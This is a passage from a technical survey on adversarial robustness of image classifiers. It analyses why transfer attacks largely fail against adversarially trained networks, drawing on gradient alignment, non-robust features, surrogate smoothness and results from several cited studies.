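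It is also unclear how much of the low transfer to the ConvNeXt and Swin networks comes from their defence, because Djilani and colleagues did not attack undefended versions. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' test, perturbations from an undefended ResNet-50 rarely fooled undefended ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin networks at this budget. If an attack would have fooled an undefended Swin-B on only 5% of images, a success rate of 0.5% against the defended version would mean that the attack retained 10% of its success, not 1%. Comparing the two versions of ResNet-50 therefore remains the better way to judge how adversarial training affects transfer.

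### Mismatched data and architectures

Attackers may not know the target's architecture or have its training data. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training in such cases on three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorcycles, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected images from Bing and from Google and trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 networks with four class balances. They then compared ordinary training with nine ways of adding perturbed or noisy images to the training data.

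Their measure, the attack mitigation rate, is one minus the share of success retained:

$$\text{AMR} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{original}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{adv}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{original}}} = 1 - R.$$

A negative rate means that the attack succeeded more often after adversarial training than before it, which happened in 20.53% of the comparisons. Marchiori and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can backfire, especially when the attacker's network differs from the target in several ways.

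They base the second part of that conclusion on how the failures divide among eight combinations of mismatches, which *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) had already defined. But the number of comparisons varies widely between combinations. Only one pair of networks in 24 matches in image source, architecture and class balance, while one in four differs in all three. The table corrects for this, assuming that the overall failure rate of 20.53% applies to the gradient-based and Square attacks that the breakdown covers.

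| Surrogate and target have | Share of comparisons (%) | Share of failures (%) | Estimated failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same architecture | 33.3 | 18.7 | 11.5 |
| Different architectures | 66.7 | 81.3 | 25.0 |
| The same image source | 50.0 | 51.9 | 21.3 |
| Different image sources | 50.0 | 48.1 | 19.8 |
| The same class balance | 25.0 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Different class balances | 75.0 | 75.6 | 20.7 |

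After the correction, only the architecture makes a clear difference. About 73% of failures involved attacks that had fooled the ordinarily trained network on less than a fifth of images. If such an attack's success rate rises from 2% to 3%, its mitigation rate is −50%, although the risk has hardly changed. Attacks transfer poorly between architectures, so these low initial success rates probably explain much of the difference in the table. Among attacks that originally succeeded on more than 60% of images, failures were rare, and the median loss was only a few per cent.

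When attacks transferred well, some forms of training sharply reduced their success. The highest mitigation rate, 96.69% on the bicycle and motorcycle images, came from a method that generated perturbations throughout training and gradually enlarged them. The other methods were weaker than the min-max training that Mądry and colleagues proposed. Most used perturbed images prepared in advance, which made up only a fifth of the training set. Eight of the nine methods changed average performance on clean images by at most 0.14%, which also suggests that the training was mild, though the tasks were easy. The failures of these methods are therefore weak evidence about the heavily trained networks on RobustBench.

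*DUMB and DUMBer* also does not measure white-box robustness. Marchiori and colleagues call the case with no mismatch "white-box", but they computed all the gradient-based attacks on undefended networks. By the definitions used here, these attacks were transfer attacks when applied to the adversarially trained networks, even when the surrogate had the same architecture and training data.

A change of dataset may matter more on harder tasks. The networks were least accurate on the images of men and women, and there adversarial training protected much less against strong attacks when the attacker's images came from the other search engine. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same method to networks that detect manipulated images. Adversarial training made those detectors more robust when attacker and defender used the same dataset, but sometimes less robust when the datasets differed.

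## Why perturbations transfer or fail to transfer

Adversarial training weakens most transfer attacks far more than it weakens white-box attacks. A defence can weaken attacks by making the classifier less sensitive to every perturbation, which affects both kinds of attack, or by changing which perturbations the classifier is sensitive to, which affects only attacks that rely on a different network.

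### Gradient size and gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, separate these effects with the same straight-line approximation that leads to FGSM. Write $g$ for the target's input gradient at the clean image and $\hat{g}$ for the surrogate's. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^{\top} g.$$

The derivation is simplest when $\epsilon$ limits the perturbation's Euclidean length (its $\ell_2$ norm) instead of the change to each pixel. The loss then rises most when the perturbation points straight along the gradient. A white-box attacker chooses $\delta = \epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$ and gains

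$$\Delta L_{\text{white-box}} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2.$$

A transfer attacker has to use the surrogate's gradient and chooses $\delta = \epsilon\, \hat{g}/\|\hat{g}\|_2$. On the target, this perturbation gains

$$\Delta L_{\text{transfer}} = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat{g}^{\top} g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The transfer attack therefore achieves the white-box gain multiplied by the gradient alignment, $\cos\theta$. An alignment of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. With a negative alignment, the transferred perturbation makes the target more confident in the right label. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

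With the usual limit of $\epsilon$ on the change to each pixel, the white-box gain is $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$ and the transfer gain is $\epsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_i)\,g_i$. The ratio of transfer gain to white-box gain is the share of the target's total slope, $\sum_i |g_i|$, in pixels where the two gradients agree in sign, minus the share in pixels where they disagree. A ratio of 0.2 means that the signs agree for 60% of the total slope.

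Even a small alignment between a perturbation and the target model's loss gradient can matter. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space of that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A perturbation with a cosine of 0.05 to the gradient would raise the loss almost 20 times as much as random noise of the same length.

The table applies the formulas to one image and three versions of a target. All the numbers are illustrative. The budget is 0.5, and the label changes once the loss rises by 0.6.

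| Target | Gradient norm | Alignment | White-box gain | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Defence that shrinks the gradient | 3 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.375 |
| Defence that also lowers the alignment | 3 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.075 |

Shrinking the gradient reduces the gain of both attacks to 37.5% of its original value. Lowering the alignment as well cuts the transfer gain to 7.5% but leaves the white-box gain at 37.5%. Measured by loss, a defence therefore weakens transfer attacks more than white-box attacks if and only if it lowers the alignment.

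The white-box attack changes the label in all three rows, but the transfer attack changes it only in the first. The transfer attack's gain was much closer to the minimum needed to change the label, so shrinking the gradient was enough to stop it. A defence can therefore reduce transfer success far more than white-box success without lowering the alignment.

The same calculation applies to preprocessing if $g$ is the gradient of the whole defended system. In the earlier eight-pixel example, the blur reduced the sum of the slopes from 16 to 6, which weakened both attacks. It also reduced the sign agreement with the bare classifier's gradient from 1 to 0, so the transferred perturbation had no effect.

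### Where the straight line fails

Demontis and colleagues expect the approximation to hold for small perturbations, and for larger ones if the classifier is close to linear. An ordinary deep network is quite nonlinear within the usual perturbation budgets. Even on an undefended network, Tramèr and colleagues found little similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations. Gradient alignment at the clean image is therefore a better guide to transfer for FGSM than for PGD, whose steps soon diverge from the first gradient's direction.

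Transfer attacks often beat white-box ones when a defence masks its gradients, although the formula rules this out because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Neither the size nor the alignment of a masked gradient measures how vulnerable the target is. Demontis and colleagues also found that transfer attacks beat white-box ones in some of their tests of poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data. They attribute this to smoother surrogates, which can lead the attacker to a better optimum than the target's own loss does.

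Their main image tests used handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeated everything ten times. The classifiers included support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. Each had a strongly and a weakly regularised version, where regularisation means penalising complexity during training. Among the classifiers that gradient attacks can be used on, the strongly regularised version always had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack.

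However, gradient size did not predict which kinds of classifier were more vulnerable. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. This is expected because gradient size alone does not determine the margin.

Alignment was a better predictor of transfer across different kinds of classifier. It correlated with the ratio of transfer error to white-box error, as the derivation predicts, and with how similar the two classifiers' perturbations were. Tests on Android malware confirmed the main findings. The account works well for small models, but the experiments did not include adversarially trained networks or large image classifiers.

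### Does adversarial training lower the alignment?

Gradients can shrink without becoming less aligned. The three-pixel cat classifier from the previous section had weights of 4, −3 and 2 before retraining and 2, −0.5 and 0.5 afterwards. The signs are the same, so FGSM produces the same perturbation for both versions, and an FGSM attack transferred from the original works exactly as well on the retrained classifier as a white-box FGSM attack.

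In real networks, adversarial training appears to change both quantities. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the input gradients of adversarially trained classifiers cluster much more tightly around zero than those of ordinary ones. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that the alignment between adversarially trained surrogates and ordinary targets fell steadily as the training budget grew. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the result also applies when the adversarially trained network is the target.

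Djilani and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether shrinking alone could explain the loss of transfer. Their universal perturbation doesn't depend on the surrogate's gradient at any particular image. It fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 8.89% of images with a budget of 4/255, and the adversarially trained one on 9.65% with a budget of 16/255. With four times the budget, the perturbation therefore fooled the defended model about as often as it had fooled the undefended one.

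The larger budget did not restore the other transfer attacks, which suggests that adversarial training did more than make the gradients smaller. At that budget, LGV succeeded on 15.45% of images, compared with 90.11% on the undefended network at 4/255, and MI-FGSM succeeded on 11.24%, compared with 57.77%. White-box PGD, however, succeeded on most images at the larger budget.

The check is rough because a fixed pattern may suit one network better than the other and the linear approximation is less accurate at 16/255. Still, shrinking alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Adversarial training probably also turns the target's gradient away from those of ordinary surrogates.

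### Non-robust features

Alignment measures how similar two networks' weaknesses are but does not explain the similarity. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes an explanation based on useful features, which are patterns in the pixels that help predict the label. Robust features still help predict the label under every permitted perturbation, while non-robust features can be reversed by a small one. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on clean images and does not discourage the use of non-robust features. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same ones, so a perturbation that reverses them fools several networks at once.

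"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment with mislabelled pictures. The researchers perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A perturbed picture of a dog might still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone. It classified unperturbed test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to tell the classes apart.

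Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on features that an attacker can reverse. The account therefore predicts that perturbations from an ordinary surrogate will mostly change features that an adversarially trained target does not use. It also predicts that a white-box attack can still succeed by changing features the target does use. Both predictions fit the results for adversarial training.

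Preprocessing and purification defences leave the classifier's features unchanged and only try to remove the perturbation, so whatever remains of it should still fool the classifier. This is consistent with the success of OPS against HGD, and of perturbations computed through a DDIM purifier against DiffPure.

The account also predicts that transfer should work better from an adversarially trained surrogate to an ordinary target than in reverse, because an ordinary network uses robust features too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks between an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Success rates were 1.4% to 6.4% from the robust network to the ordinary one, and 0.4% to 2.2% in the opposite direction. Most of the attacks showed the predicted difference, although one, OPS, showed none. The difference was small, perhaps because changing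 robust features takes larger perturbations.

The first-order formula also predicts the asymmetry. The alignment is the same in both directions, but the ordinary network has larger gradients, so the gain is larger when that network is the target. Transfer rates alone are therefore not enough to determine which account is right. The best evidence for non-robust features is the mislabelling experiment, which doesn't depend on transfer rates.

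### Smooth surrogates

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer et al., 2021) reports that surrogates adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget often produce perturbations that transfer better than those from ordinary networks. The advantage disappears when the budget is large.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain this rise and fall as a trade-off between alignment and smoothness. They measure smoothness by $\sigma$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A lower $\sigma$ means a smoother loss, whose gradient changes less sharply as the image changes. On a smooth surrogate, the gradient computed at one point stays useful farther from that point, and the attacker encounters fewer small peaks in the loss that are specific to that network.

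Adversarial training makes a network smoother because it penalises curvature. If an image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the slope there is zero, and the worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\epsilon^2.$$

Training against that perturbation therefore reduces $\sigma$. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' measurements, $\sigma$ dropped steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while alignment with ordinary targets kept falling. The early gain in smoothness, combined with the continuing loss of alignment, would produce the observed rise and fall in transfer.

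They suspect that alignment falls because adversarial training adds images to the training data that lie outside the range of natural photographs. To test this, they trained surrogates with other changes to the data. Mixup blends pairs of images, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, Cutout blanks out a patch, and label smoothing makes the training labels less certain. All four lowered the alignment, and transfer usually got worse. The results fit the hypothesis but do not isolate the effect of changing the data, because some of these methods also changed the surrogates' smoothness.

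They also trained surrogates to be smooth without altering the data. Jacobian regularisation penalises the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights that keep the loss low even when changed slightly. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of PGD perturbations at 8/255 against three ordinary targets on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

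| Training of the surrogate | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | 42.7 | 18.3 |
| CutMix, stronger setting | 8.9 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Adversarial training | 52.1 | 68.7 | 59.3 |
| SAM | 58.7 | 72.8 | 42.3 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 68.5 | 87.0 | 67.6 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularisation | 76.6 | 93.6 | 73.1 |

The attack algorithm and budget were the same in every row, yet success against DenseNet-121 ranged from 9.3% to 93.6%. A defence tested with only one ordinary surrogate may therefore look much safer than it is.

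Results on CIFAR-10 show that lower alignment can reduce transfer. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, adversarial training of the surrogate raised attack success against VGG-16 from 42.3% to 50.3% but lowered it against DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3%. Training the surrogate with SAM, which preserves alignment better, raised success against both models, to 64.3% and 88.5% respectively.

All these targets had ordinary training. On this account, a smoother surrogate should help against a defended target only to the extent that the surrogate's gradient still points in a direction that affects the target. Smoothness lets the attacker find a good maximum of the surrogate's loss, but that maximum may be irrelevant to a network that relies on different features.

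### Flat maxima

An attacker can also look for smoother regions without retraining the surrogate. To avoid the narrow peaks that cause overfitting, the attacker prefers a perturbation whose neighbours also produce a high loss, which one can write as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_{\|u\|\le\rho}\; L_s(x+\delta+u),$$

where $L_s$ is the surrogate's loss and $\rho$ is the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose, for illustration, that the surrogate's loss reaches 5 on a narrow peak and 3 on a broad plateau. If the target's loss has the same shape but lies slightly to one side, the perturbation from the peak may land where the target's loss is only 1, while the one from the plateau still gets 3.

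On this account, if overfitting is what stops perturbations from transferring to a defended target, flat maxima should restore much of the transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested several attacks, including MEF, which searches for flat maxima. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 4/255, MEF succeeded about three times as often as PGD against other undefended networks. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, it succeeded on only six of 500 images, compared with two for PGD.

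When Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed MEF directly on the adversarially trained network, it succeeded on 18.6% of images. Overfitting to the surrogate makes transfer worse, but removing it in this way raises the success rate very little. Something else must account for most of the difficulty, and a lack of alignment is the obvious candidate.

### An upper bound on transfer

Some researchers have tried to turn smoothness and alignment into a guarantee. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, use an upper bound on the probability that a perturbation transfers from a surrogate $F$ to a target $G$. They count a transfer when both networks classify the clean image correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. Their bound is

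$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F}{D_F} + \frac{\xi_G}{D_G},$$

where, for each network $M$,

$$D_M = \ell_M - \epsilon B_M\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\bar{S}}{2}}\right) - \bar{\sigma}_M\,\epsilon^2.$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\xi_M$ is the network's average loss on clean images, so a more accurate network has a lower bound.
- $\ell_M$ is the smallest loss that the network assigns to any wrong label on any clean image. It is large only if the network confidently rejects every wrong label on every image.
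- $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, here a limit on Euclidean length.
- $B_M$ is a limit on the size of the network's input gradient.
- $\bar{S}$ is the highest gradient alignment between the two networks on any image.
- $\bar{\sigma}_M$ is the highest curvature of the network's loss, with lower values meaning a smoother network.

The square root $\sqrt{(1+\cos\theta)/2}$ equals $\cos(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between two gradients. A perturbation that has to work on both networks does best when it points halfway between their gradients, at an angle of $\theta/2$ to each.

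The bound comes from *TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), which assumes the same limits on gradient size and curvature for both networks. Zimmer and Karame allow the limits to differ, so that a defender can examine the effect of changing only the target.

The bound holds only if both denominators are positive, which is a very restrictive condition. If a two-class network is 99% sure of the right label on an image, the wrong label has a loss of 4.6. To change the prediction, a white-box attack must reduce that loss by at least 3.9, to 0.69 or less, so $\epsilon B_M$ must be at least 3.9. The middle term of $D_M$ is then at least 6.7, even if the two networks' gradients are perpendicular. This is more than 4.6, so the denominator is negative and the bound does not apply.

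With perpendicular gradients, the same thing happens once a white-box attack can change even one prediction made with more than about 81% confidence. White-box attacks can do this to an ordinary network at any budget where they are a serious problem. The bound can help identify which properties matter, but it doesn't limit transfer in the experiments described so far.

### Smooth targets that resist transfer

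Zimmer and Karame conclude that the upper bound on transfer is lower for less smooth targets, which should therefore be harder to transfer to. Adversarially trained targets seem to contradict this, since they are smooth yet resist transfer from ordinary networks very well.

The formula as printed also supports the opposite conclusion. If the target becomes less smooth, $\bar{\sigma}_G$ grows, the denominator shrinks, and the bound rises. Yang, Li and colleagues interpret it this way and recommend smoother networks with smaller gradients.

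Zimmer and Karame make a target less smooth by changing its training settings, chiefly by lowering the learning rate, and their argument relies on this also lowering the target's alignment with the surrogate. The median alignment they measured was about 0.25 at high learning rates and approached 0 as the rate fell. But alignment has little weight in the formula, where reducing $\bar{S}$ from 0.25 to 0 lowers the factor in brackets only from 1.79 to 1.71.

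Curvature can easily outweigh this. For example, suppose $\xi_G = 0.05$, $\ell_G = 3$, $\epsilon = 0.5$, $B_G = 1$ and $\bar{\sigma}_G = 2$. Lowering the alignment from 0.25 to 0 reduces the target's term in the bound from 3.1% to 3.0%, but if $\bar{\sigma}_G$ also doubles to 4, the term rises to 4.4%. The proposition therefore does not follow from the bound without a further assumption about how much each quantity changes.

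Their experiments do not depend on the bound, and low learning rates did make transfer harder. But the same paper contains evidence that smoothness is not a weakness. They tested with a transfer attack called Common Weakness, which used ten ordinary surrogates and searched for flat maxima. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best single network they found by tuning settings kept 51% accuracy under this attack, while an adversarially trained network kept 69%. Adversarial training also did much better against a query attack, at 68% compared with 30%. The two networks may differ in more than their training method, but smoothness clearly did not stop the adversarially trained network from resisting transfer well.

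The first-order formula resolves most of the conflict because it does not include curvature. In the formula, transfer depends on the size of the target's gradient multiplied by its alignment with the surrogate's gradient. A low learning rate reduces this product by bringing the alignment close to zero, even if the target's gradient grows. Adversarial training probably reduces both factors. Both methods lower transfer, although a low learning rate makes the network rougher and adversarial training makes it smoother.

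Lower alignment without smaller gradients gives no protection against white-box attacks. The two methods therefore differ in their effect on white-box attacks, even when they get similar results in a transfer test.

Smoothness still affects how reliable the formula is. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that two networks can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have nearly identical decision boundaries, if the boundaries are jagged enough. Then zero alignment at the clean image is weak evidence about whether a larger perturbation will transfer. When both networks are smooth, their gradients change slowly, so alignment at the clean image describes more of the permitted region and is a better sign of whether transfer will be high or low.

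Their experiments with ensembles, groups of networks that make a joint prediction, support this view. They trained the members to have perpendicular gradients, so that a perturbation that fooled one would not fool the others. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients had 0.0% accuracy under white-box PGD with a budget of 0.01. Also penalising large gradients at the training images raised accuracy to 15.7%, and penalising them throughout a neighbourhood of each image raised it to 50.5%. Smaller gradients make each member more robust by itself, so not all of the improvement came from reduced transfer between members.

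### Sensitivity maps

Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for shared weaknesses in larger networks. They argue that the plain cosine of two gradients is a poor guide for adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are close to zero at most pixels. Their adversarial sensitivity maps keep only the sign of the gradient where it is large enough to matter. Each colour value of each pixel gets the label

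$$\ell_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |g_i| \le \tau,\\ \mathrm{sign}(g_i) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.00001. They then compute the cosine between two networks' maps and average it over 100 images.

For a four-pixel image, one map might be (1, 0, −1, 1) and another (1, −1, 0, 1). The maps agree at two pixels and have three non-zero labels each, so their similarity is 2/3. A pixel just above the sensitivity threshold counts as much as a very sensitive one. This suits attacks that limit the change to each pixel, because they also use only the sign.

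One study compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. The similarity was close to zero between ordinary networks and between ordinary and adversarially trained ones, but consistently positive among adversarially trained networks, despite their different architectures. The sensitive pixels of the adversarially trained networks were concentrated on meaningful parts of the picture, while the maps of ordinary networks looked noisy. PGD's normalised transfer rate was also higher among adversarially trained networks than between other pairs. The image encoders of vision-language models behaved similarly.

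These results fit the idea that adversarially trained networks come to rely on similar robust features, but the correlation does not prove that shared sensitivity causes the transfer. The eight networks form 28 pairs, and the correlation comes mostly from the difference between the six pairs of robust networks and the other 22. Anything else the robust networks have in common could produce the same difference.

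Attacks can also transfer between networks whose maps have a similarity near zero. The maps of ordinary networks barely agree, yet OPS perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary networks on most images at 16/255. The maps show the gradient only at the clean image, and a strong transfer attack may find shared weaknesses farther from it.

For the same reason, the maps cannot explain why adversarial training stops transfer from ordinary networks. To explain it, the maps would have to be more similar between two ordinary networks than between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, but both similarities are close to zero. Smaller gradients in the defended network could account for part of the difference in transfer, but the maps don't record gradient size. Zhang, Hu and colleagues' measurements at increasing training budgets are better evidence that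 alignment falls.

The scoring rule may also make ordinary networks look less similar than they are. A network that is almost certain of the right label has a very small loss gradient, which can fall below the threshold at every pixel and leave the map empty. Wang, Zheng and colleagues set the similarity to zero whenever a map is empty. Ordinary networks have noisy maps, so this probably doesn't happen often enough to explain the whole result.

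Many purifiers have no usable gradient, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped them differently. They added random noise of 16/255 to an image five times and recorded how each purifier's output changed. They label a location 0 if the output there never changes by more than 2/255, −1 if it always changes in the same direction regardless of the noise's sign, and 1 otherwise. They interpret a 1 as a location that an attacker can still use.

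Every pair of purifiers had a positive similarity on this measure. But matching labels of −1 raise the score as much as matching labels of 1, so purifiers can score as similar because they suppress noise in the same places, even if they don't share vulnerabilities. The simple filters had a positive similarity to DiffPure, yet PGD perturbations computed through those filters rarely got past DiffPure.

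Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain that failure by arguing that a stronger purifier removes the changes that an attack through a weak filter relies on. Their explanation depends on how much each purifier suppresses, which a similarity score does not measure.

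## Surrogates that share the target's defence

Most of the transfer attacks that failed against adversarially trained networks used undefended surrogates. An attacker who suspects that a target is adversarially trained can download a surrogate with the same defence from RobustBench, which offers many such networks. Adversarially trained networks seem to rely on similar features, so perturbations should transfer between them more easily. At a budget of 4/255, switching to an adversarially trained surrogate makes most transfer attacks succeed several times as often, but white-box attacks on the same targets still succeed about three to six times as often as the improved transfer attacks.

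### The same attacks from a robust surrogate

Djilani and colleagues used an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate, then an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, so differences in success rate should come mostly from the surrogate's training. BASES and TREMBA need several surrogates, and the robust ensemble used for them included an adversarially trained Swin-B. The table gives success rates in per cent at 4/255 against an undefended ResNet-50 and a heavily defended Swin-L.

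| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50, ordinary surrogate | Undefended ResNet-50, robust surrogate | Defended Swin-L, ordinary surrogate | Defended Swin-L, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62 | 15.96 | 0.51 | 8.94 |
| TI-FGSM | 41.50 | 8.48 | 1.22 | 6.78 |
| VMI-FGSM | 61.22 | 16.47 | 0.74 | 8.95 |
| Admix | 64.75 | 15.22 | 0.93 | 8.21 |
| Ghost | 49.36 | 17.95 | 0.53 | 8.16 |
| LGV | 87.39 | 81.34 | 1.10 | 1.57 |
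| UAP | 7.11 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| BASES (hybrid) | 81.08 | 17.94 | 1.26 | 12.55 |
| TREMBA (hybrid) | 89.56 | 67.54 | 1.25 | 4.40 |

With a robust surrogate, Ghost's success rate against Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. Across eleven attacks and four defended targets, robust surrogates raised success rates by about 6.5 percentage points on average, but against the undefended ResNet-50 they lowered them by 35 points. Over 1,000 images, robust targets' gradients aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even across architectures.

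The next table compares AutoAttack, run with white-box access, with the strongest attack that makes no queries, on the same targets. The difference in their success rates shows how much of the transfer attack's weakness comes from using a surrogate. The last target in the table combines a robust network with an ordinary one.

| Defended target | AutoAttack (%) | Best transfer, ordinary surrogate (%) | Best transfer, robust surrogate (%) | Robust-surrogate transfer as a share of AutoAttack (%) |
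|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 2.17 | 14.40 | 28 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 1.19 | 9.74 | 38 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 1.22 | 8.95 | 34 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L with Swin-L | 25.48 | 2.79 | 7.59 | 30 |

With an ordinary surrogate, the best transfer attack reaches only 4–11% of AutoAttack's success rate. A robust surrogate raises that to 28–38%, closing a fifth to a third of the percentage-point gap with AutoAttack. The gain is smallest against the mixed system, probably because attacks built on ordinary surrogates could already exploit its ordinary half.

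LGV hardly benefits from a robust surrogate against Swin-L because its extra training destroys the surrogate's robustness. Djilani and colleagues tested ten networks that LGV had collected from the robust surrogate and found that all had 0% robust accuracy, while ten Ghost variants of the same surrogate averaged 51.54%. LGV had in effect turned the robust surrogate into an ordinary one, which also explains its 81.34% success against the undefended ResNet-50. An evaluator who starts LGV from a robust network has therefore not tested the defence against a robust surrogate.

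BASES came closest to white-box success on Swin-L, reaching almost half of AutoAttack's rate. It had two advantages over the single-surrogate attacks: it could query the target, and its ensemble contained a smaller Swin network that the same research group had adversarially trained in the same way as the target.

The queries probably mattered less. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested ensemble attacks of this kind in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some with robust targets. Using the target's outputs to refine the attack helped little or not at all. A plain average of the surrogates worked better, with queries used only to check whether a perturbation had succeeded. Success depended mostly on how closely the surrogates resembled the target. A pure transfer attack on the two robust networks might therefore come close to BASES's 12.55%, though Djilani and colleagues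 did not run one.

*TransferBench* found that the published methods did worse than simple baselines in every scenario, and Brau and colleagues call attacks on robust models "still an open problem". These results do not suggest that larger ensembles will close the rest of the gap. However, the robust scenario is defined by its targets rather than its surrogates, so it is weaker evidence about what an ensemble of adversarially trained surrogates could achieve.

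### A test across 181 networks

The comparison by Djilani and colleagues uses one single-network surrogate and four defended targets. Fenaux and colleagues ran a much broader test with nine attacks and 181 networks, and set budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For each dataset they chose three defended surrogates, those with the lowest, median and highest robustness under white-box AutoAttack. The table gives the average error rate in per cent, with the increase over the clean error rate in brackets.

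| Dataset | Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 77.4 (+71.4) | 14.8 (+2.5) |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 25.3 (+19.3) | 20.4 (+8.1) |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 57.4 (+33.3) | 30.0 (+1.7) |
| ImageNet | Defended | 31.3 (+7.1) | 32.3 (+4.0) |

On both datasets, attacks did more damage when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. A mismatch reduced attack success much more when the target was undefended, simply because matched attacks succeeded more often against undefended targets, so their success rate could drop further.

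These averages include two attacks, BIA and SSAH, that a sensible attacker would drop because they barely worked on defended targets from any surrogate. With VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, defended targets lost 3.4 percentage points of accuracy when the surrogates were undefended and 17.2 points with the median defended surrogate. On ImageNet, the same attack caused losses of 1.7 and 8.1 points.

Even the average drop of 17.2 points from transfer attacks is smaller than the drop from white-box attacks. According to RobustBench, white-box attacks lower the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network by about 20 points, and that of Mądry and colleagues' network by more than 40. The transfer average covers 66 defended networks, most of them less robust than the top one.

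The attacker does not seem to need an especially robust surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each as a surrogate to attack all the others. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its transfer success was between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but there was no sign of a strong one.

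### Whether to reveal the defence

If the attacker does better by matching the target's defence, a defender might gain by keeping it secret. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker chooses an undefended or defended surrogate and the defender chooses an undefended or defended target. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the payoffs in per cent are:

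| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A defender who openly uses a defended network will face a defended surrogate and an error rate of 36.41%. If both sides choose in secret, the defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended network. Let $q$ be the probability of doing so. The attacker gains nothing by favouring one surrogate over the other when

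$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q),$$

which gives $q \approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy is therefore worth 0.34 points. Across the nine attacks and two datasets, it helped the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the benefit fell to 0.18 points on ImageNet and to nothing on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. The conflict in this game is very small and comes from revealing which network is in use. A defender could publish the 21.5% probability without losing anything, because neither surrogate would then give the attacker more than 36.07%. The game also leaves out white-box and query attacks, to which the defender would be highly vulnerable when using the undefended network, about a fifth of the time. It also does not let the attacker attack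 both kinds of surrogate at once.

The payoffs matter more than the value of secrecy. Researchers who test a defence only with undefended surrogates would measure 30.01% error, which understates the error by more than six percentage points.

### Transfer among robust networks

Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed attacks on each of four adversarially trained networks and tested them on the other three. The table gives success rates in per cent at 4/255, with white-box results in brackets.

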